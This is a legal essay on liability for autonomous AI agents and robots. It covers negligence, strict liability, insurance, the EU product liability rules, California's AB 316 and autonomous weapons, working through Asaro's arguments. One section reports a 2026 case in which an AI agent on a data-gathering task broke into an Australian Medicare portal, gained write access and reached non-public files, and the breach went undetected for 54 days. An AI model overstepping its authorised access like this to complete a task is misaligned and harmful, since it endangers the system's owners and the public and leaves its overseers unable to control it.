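Casey (2019) argued in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* that negligence law copes with robots much better than most scholars suppose. In December 2017, a self-driving car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, started to change lanes in San Francisco at twelve miles an hour. It returned to its lane and clipped a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, who had moved into the gap. The police blamed Nilsson. He sued General Motors, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. This was probably the first such accusation in an American court.

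Casey argues that fault, like any other fact, can be inferred from circumstantial evidence. A victim like Nilsson would therefore not have to find the mistake in millions of lines of software, which many scholars had assumed would be necessary. Under an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court may infer carelessness from the mere fact that an accident happened. Robots also record what they sense, so investigators can reconstruct a crash in much more detail than usual. Casey's evidence includes more than eighty reported accidents in California involving fully automated driving, and he says conventional analysis had successfully dealt with the accidents that had occurred so far.

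This is a better answer to the problem of proof than to Asaro's problem. A car's records can show that it moved into an occupied lane, but not whether its designers should have expected it to learn to do that. Nilsson's claim suggests that a court could instead compare the car's driving with a careful human driver's and make the company pay if the car did worse. What the designers had foreseen would then hardly matter. The comparison is easy for driving, because people broadly agree on what careful driving is, but harder for work that no human does.

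More recent legal work on AI agents, such as *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), also tends to hold whoever deployed the agent responsible, rather than the agent itself. This identifies a defendant, which Asaro thought might be missing, but that defendant may not have been able to understand or control the risk.

### The Medicare breach

A real case arose in 2026 with an agent built by the American company OpenAI. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, explains that the agent's task was to find figures on Australia's spending on medicines as part of an internal test. On 18 June it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and gained the ability to write files to the server. The government found no evidence that it had reached patient records, although Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent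 Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response to it.

OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and told the agency that runs the portal on 10 September. Asaro's kill switch was useless during those 54 days because nobody at the company knew about the breach. The policy lever was more usable, because once the breach was revealed, the Australian government knew which company to deal with.

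The breach may have been foreseeable. OpenAI said that its models had taken "actions we did not intend", according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). But a court would more likely ask whether a careful developer should have expected an agent with internet access to break into something while trying to finish a task. Negligence doesn't require anyone to have predicted an attack on this particular portal. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the company could easily have prevented the hacks, for example by disconnecting the computer from the internet. Dana McKay of RMIT University objected to calling the behaviour "misaligned", because the models "are programmed to overcome obstacles". Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports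 that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. No court has ruled on this, but it sounds like an ordinary argument about carelessness.

Criminal law fits Asaro's diagnosis better. He had said that prosecutors could hold the people who operate an artificial agent criminally liable only by proving intent, or a foreseeable risk serious enough for criminal negligence. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, described much the same obstacle in an interview with Information Age. One possible offence was unauthorised access to restricted data. Because an agent has no legal personality, it cannot intend or know anything in law, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed it had the necessary intent or knowledge. Hattie thought this would be "very difficult" if they had not directed or foreseen what the agent did.

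Commentators disagreed about how to describe the agent's part in this. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* describes the model as hacking "of its own volition". The Australian economist John Quiggin (2026), in *If a chatbot prompt like ‘find Australian medicine statistics’*, compares the breach to recent failures at two telephone companies, Telstra and Optus, which left many people unable to call the emergency services. He points out that people blamed the corporations for those failures, not the computers they operated. He is right about who should answer for the breach, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that somebody at OpenAI intended it.

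Australia may instead create a new offence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach, including developing options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Taylor (2026), in *Humans or robots?*, quotes the lawyer Avinash Singh, who says that no Australian criminal offence now covers harm that AI causes without human intent or negligence. The new offence could close that gap by making companies liable for harm they failed to prevent, and Parliament could pass it without a new theory of machine agency.

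The operator in this breach was easy to identify, because OpenAI had built the model, was training it and had set it the task. Suppose instead that a small research firm had rented the agent and used it for months, while it went on learning from the firm's files. If the agent had then broken into the portal, OpenAI could have blamed what it learned at the firm, and the firm could have said that it had no way of knowing what the agent had learned. A "failure to prevent" offence would have to specify which of them should have prevented the breach.

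## Would strict liability, insurance or prohibition solve the problem?

A legislature could decide in advance who pays for a harm, which would avoid the question of who should have prevented it. In 2016, Asaro considered several ways of doing this and thought none would be enough.

Asaro wanted victims to receive adequate compensation, so someone with enough money has to be liable, such as a large company or an insurance pool. He also wanted whoever pays to be able to understand and control the risk. These aims conflict more often than he admits, because the party with the most money may have little control over the machine, which may be controlled by someone with almost no money.

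### The remedies Asaro doubted

Asaro accepts that joint and several liability, under which any one liable party may have to pay the full damages, works well when one of the liable parties is a large company or a government. But he worries that it gives manufacturers a reason to lock their products against modification, since they may have to pay for harm caused by other people's changes. That would hurt hobbyists and open-source programmers, who publish code for anyone to modify. Asaro concedes, however, that these communities have little money to compensate strangers whom their products harm.

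The rule also cannot apply until a court finds at least one party liable, so it does not help the victim if the law requires fault and nobody was at fault.

Strict liability does help in that case. The law already applies it to people who keep wild animals: if a tiger escapes, its keeper pays for any harm it does. Asaro contrasts wild animals with domesticated ones, which people expect to be harmless in normal circumstances and which the law treats more leniently. Some roboticists had suggested classifying robots this way. Asaro asks how anyone would know that a robot was domesticated, and that it would stay that way. A program that keeps learning might become dangerous long after somebody bought it as domesticated.

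A legislature could make owners strictly liable for every agent that keeps learning after its release, as the law does for owners of tigers. Owners would then know which rule applied to them, but they would still face a large and uncertain risk. Asaro expected many people to avoid making or using such agents, or to go out of business soon after they started.

Insurance can turn an uncertain loss into a regular payment, but the insurer has to estimate the risk first. Asaro thought that estimating it would probably require some way of making the agents more predictable, so part of the problem has to be solved before insurance can help. He also doubted that insurance could cover catastrophes.

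Rachum-Twaig (2020), in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, adds some practical difficulties with compulsory insurance. A robot might have an American manufacturer, a British operator and a Japanese user, and all three countries would need to adopt the scheme. It is also unclear who should buy the policy. Making drivers pay for car insurance is reasonably fair because they cause most car accidents and also suffer from them, but there is no equally obvious group to charge for robots. Rachum-Twaig still thinks compulsory insurance could work for driverless cars because they are similar enough to ordinary cars.

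Finally, Asaro criticized the idea of designing accountability into the whole system of people and machines. He objected that this, like strict liability, manages autonomous agents without explaining what their autonomy is or how to regulate it. That may be true, but victims can be compensated for damage to their home without that explanation.

### A $200,000 fire

Suppose a wealthy software company publishes a free program that controls household equipment. A hobbyist changes the code so that the program can learn its own heating schedule. One night it overheats a garage heater and starts a fire that does $200,000 of damage to a neighbour's house. The hobbyist has only $10,000. For rules that depend on fault, assume that a court holds the company 10 per cent responsible and the hobbyist 90 per cent, unless otherwise stated in the table.

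| Rule | Company pays | Hobbyist pays | Neighbour's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if neither was careless | $0 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Negligence, if each owes only its own share | $20,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $190,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Strict liability for the owner | $0 | $10,000 | $190,000 |
| Strict liability for the original developer | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |
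| Compulsory insurance for the owner | $0 | The premium | $0 |

Under joint and several liability, the company pays the neighbour in full and then claims $180,000 from the hobbyist, who can pay only $10,000. The company ends up paying nine and a half times its share, for changes it did not make. Strict liability for the owner puts the liability on the hobbyist, who was in the best position to prevent the fire, but the neighbour recovers almost nothing.

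Insurance does better than either if the insurer knows how often such programs cause fires. If one in a thousand causes a fire like this each year, the insurer needs $200 a year from each owner to cover the claims. If the rate is one in fifty, it needs $4,000. An insurer that cannot tell which rate is right may charge the higher price or refuse to sell a policy. It could also offer the lower price only to owners who put a fixed limit on the heater's temperature, which would give the hobbyist a reason to make the program more predictable.

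### Four routes

Asaro thought society had four options. A precautionary approach would prohibit autonomous agents, including many useful ones. A permissive approach would allow them and accept the harm they cause without developing a better way to regulate autonomy. Some victims would get no compensation, and he expected a public backlash. A third option was to impose heavy liability, which would confine the agents to industries rich enough to bear it. The fourth, which he preferred, was to rethink agency, causation and responsibility.

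In a footnote, Asaro gives Samir Chopra and Laurence White's 2011 book, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, as an example of the permissive approach. That approach does without a theory, but the book's title suggests that it offers one. Their earlier paper, *Artificial Agents*, also makes the label "permissive" look unfair, at least for contracts.

Suppose a shop's pricing agent behaves erratically and sells a $2,000 laptop for $1,200. Chopra and White work out who would bear the loss under several legal models. If the law treats the agent as a tool, the shop is generally bound by the sale, though it may be able to recover its loss from the agent's designer. If the law treats the agent like a human sales representative but doesn't make it a legal person, the shop can disown a sale the agent had no authority to make. The customer then cannot sue the agent, but might have a claim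 against its designer. If the agent is a legal person, the customer can sue it.

Chopra and White say that the choice depends on who should bear the risk of erratic behaviour, a question they leave to the economics of law. Asaro has a point, since some of their models leave customers with losses. But Chopra and White were adapting the law's idea of an agent to fit machines, which is closer to the rethinking he wanted than to permission.

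### Does strict liability slow adoption?

Asaro's main practical objection to strict liability is that it would delay useful technology. In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) use an economic model to defend a version of strict liability. Under their rule, if only the operator or only the victim was careless, that person bears the loss. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect.

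They write the expected loss from accidents as (wz/r) × p(x, y) × L. Here w is how much the operator uses the robot, and z is how much the potential victim engages in the activity that exposes them to it. The probability of an accident is p(x, y), which falls as the operator's care (x) and the victim's care (y) increase. L is the size of the loss, and r is what the manufacturer spends on research and development, including safety, so doubling r halves the expected loss.

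Research spending is at its best level when one more dollar reduces expected accident losses by one dollar, or wzpL/r² = 1. Suppose wzpL is 100, with money measured in millions of dollars. If the manufacturer spends $5 million on research, the expected loss is $20 million and the total cost is $25 million. If it spends $10 million, the expected loss is $10 million and the total is $20 million, the lowest possible. If it spends $20 million, the total is $25 million. In this model, a manufacturer that pays for all accidents would therefore spend $10 million on research, while one that never pays for them has no reason to spend more than it must.

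Guerra and colleagues conclude that competition would then favour safer robots, because the price of a dangerous one has to cover more claims. Manufacturers could also charge by use, such as by the mile, so that heavier users pay for the extra risk. Without such a charge, careful operators would use their robots too much, because they would not pay for the accidents.

If this is right, slower adoption is not always bad, since some robots may be affordable only because their victims bear part of the cost. But the model assumes a manufacturer that can estimate the risk and afford the claims, while Asaro worried about uncertain risks and small firms. It also excludes robots that operate entirely without human control, which trouble him most. The rule might not help the neighbour in the fire example either. Guerra and colleagues say an operator may be negligent for altering a robot's software.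 If the court agreed, the hobbyist would owe the full damages, but the neighbour would collect only $10,000.

Rachum-Twaig is closer to Asaro. The usual economic case for strict liability is that the liable party is in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them. If nobody can predict what a robot will do, the manufacturer may know no more about the risk than anyone else, and strict liability may lead it to develop too little. I think this argument goes too far only if it means that manufacturers are as helpless as victims. Even without predicting a particular accident, a manufacturer can decide how long to test a robot, what limits to give it and whether to sell it.

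Rachum-Twaig's own proposal relies on this sort of control. Designers and operators would have to monitor robots for unusual behaviour, include an emergency brake and keep supplying software fixes. A court would presume that anyone who failed in these duties was negligent. Anyone who met them would have a partial "safe harbour", meaning that product liability would not apply and the victim would have to prove negligence. Companies would know what the law expected of them, as Asaro wanted. But a victim might get nothing from a company that had met its duties, and Rachum-Twaig accepts that victims will sometimes bear their own losses.

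Asaro named self-driving cars, along with financial trading and medical robots, as areas where heavy liability might work because the profits were large enough. Axios' *A brave new world* (2018) reported that Volvo, Google and Mercedes had already said they would accept full liability. Their promises are little evidence against his prediction that strict liability would be an obstacle, which is mainly about people with smaller budgets. Even a thriving driverless taxi business would not refute it. To find out whether liability had slowed that business down, one would have to compare similar services under different rules, including what each paid in premiums and claims per mile.

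### What lawmakers chose

European lawmakers chose strict liability when they revised the Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The preamble to the revised text, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

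Under the directive, the victim still has to prove a defect, but if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect is likely. The court must then presume the defect unless the manufacturer rebuts this. Manufacturers have a defence if the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may remove this defence for some kinds of product.

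Manufacturers of learning machines will probably try that defence, and a court would then have to decide what the defect was. It might be the particular behaviour that the machine learned, which perhaps nobody could have discovered, or the decision to let the machine learn without adequate limits, which the manufacturer already knew about.

Some of the directive's exceptions address Asaro's concern for small innovators. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that uses a small software firm's code can also agree not to pass a claim on to the firm, though the victim can still sue either of them.

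Other exceptions in the directive leave some harms caused by autonomous agents uncovered. Only human beings can claim compensation, and only for injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. The directive would not normally cover savings that an agent wasted on bad investments, or a break-in at a government portal like Australia's.

In the fire example, the neighbour's claim would depend on details that have little to do with the size of the loss:

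- If the company published the program outside any commercial activity, the directive would not apply to it.
- If it supplied the program commercially and the original code was defective, the neighbour could recover the full $200,000 from the company.
- If the hobbyist's changes introduced the defect, the company would probably have a defence. The hobbyist would not be liable as a manufacturer either, having used the program only at home.

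In the last case, the neighbour would have to sue the hobbyist for carelessness under national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with claims based on fault. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. It did so that October. The directive might have helped the neighbour win, but the hobbyist would still have had only $10,000.

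California's legislature passed a narrower law, *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to the law firm Baker Botts, it took effect on 1 January 2026. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, the California Senate Judiciary Committee found no case in which this defence had succeeded. Air Canada had made a similar argument after its chatbot gave a passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong advice about a bereavement fare. It called the chatbot a "separate legal entity", but a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

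Business groups feared that the draft would also keep out relevant evidence about how an AI system worked. The final text, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability and point to other people's fault. The hobbyist could not blame the program for the fire, but the company could argue that the hobbyist was at fault. Both could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the program learned, the argument Asaro took seriously. The law helps counter the early temptation he described, to call a machine an agent so that its owner can escape responsibility, but it does not help a victim who cannot prove negligence.

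### Why weapons are different

Asaro wanted to prohibit machines from making decisions to kill, but not autonomous agents in general. In a later interview for Davey (2016), *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, he said a "good start" would be to ban the automation of decisions about violent and lethal force and to concentrate on managing the safety risks of beneficial systems. He was more definite here than in his paper, where he had compared the four routes without separating weapons from civil machines.

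One reason for the distinction is intention. A driverless car that kills a pedestrian has failed at its task, but a weapon may kill because it is working properly. Asaro thinks that people who intend harm have a special duty to make sure they use the weapon only in legitimate circumstances. Another reason is that liability hardly exists in war. An army can sue the supplier of a faulty weapon, but someone whom the weapon wrongly targets has "no real legal recourse". The threat of paying damages therefore cannot discourage wrongful targeting in the way it might discourage unsafe cars.

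The lack of recourse does not by itself justify a ban on autonomous weapons in particular, because victims of ordinary bombs face much the same problem. Asaro also thinks commanders feel less responsible for machines they cannot predict, a concern more specific to autonomy. If he is right, autonomous weapons weaken commanders' sense of responsibility where victims already have no useful claim. But this is a psychological prediction, and the interview includes no experimental evidence for it. The case for a ban is stronger if it also rests on the moral objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill.

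For weapons, Asaro calls for meaningful human control, in which a person understands and directs a system's use well enough to answer for it. He told Davey that a system "has to allow humans to actually exercise their moral agency", and wanted commanders to show that they could control it before they used it in war. These demands fall partly on weapons designers. That is in tension with the 2016 paper, where he dismissed the idea of designing accountability into systems, especially since the proposal he cited there was an address to a United Nations meeting about autonomous weapons.

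The two positions can be reconciled to some extent. Meaningful human control limits a weapon's autonomy by reserving the decision to kill for a person. A civil system with designed-in accountability might let the machine decide and only ensure that somebody is held responsible for the result. Asaro could reasonably demand meaningful human control for weapons while doubting that designed-in accountability would solve the liability problem for shopping agents.

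But Asaro's own standard for civil systems also depends on design, because it requires "controls over the system", which engineers would have to build. A hobbyist who could set a maximum temperature and switch the heater off remotely would be in a fairer position than one who could do neither, even without a new theory of agency.
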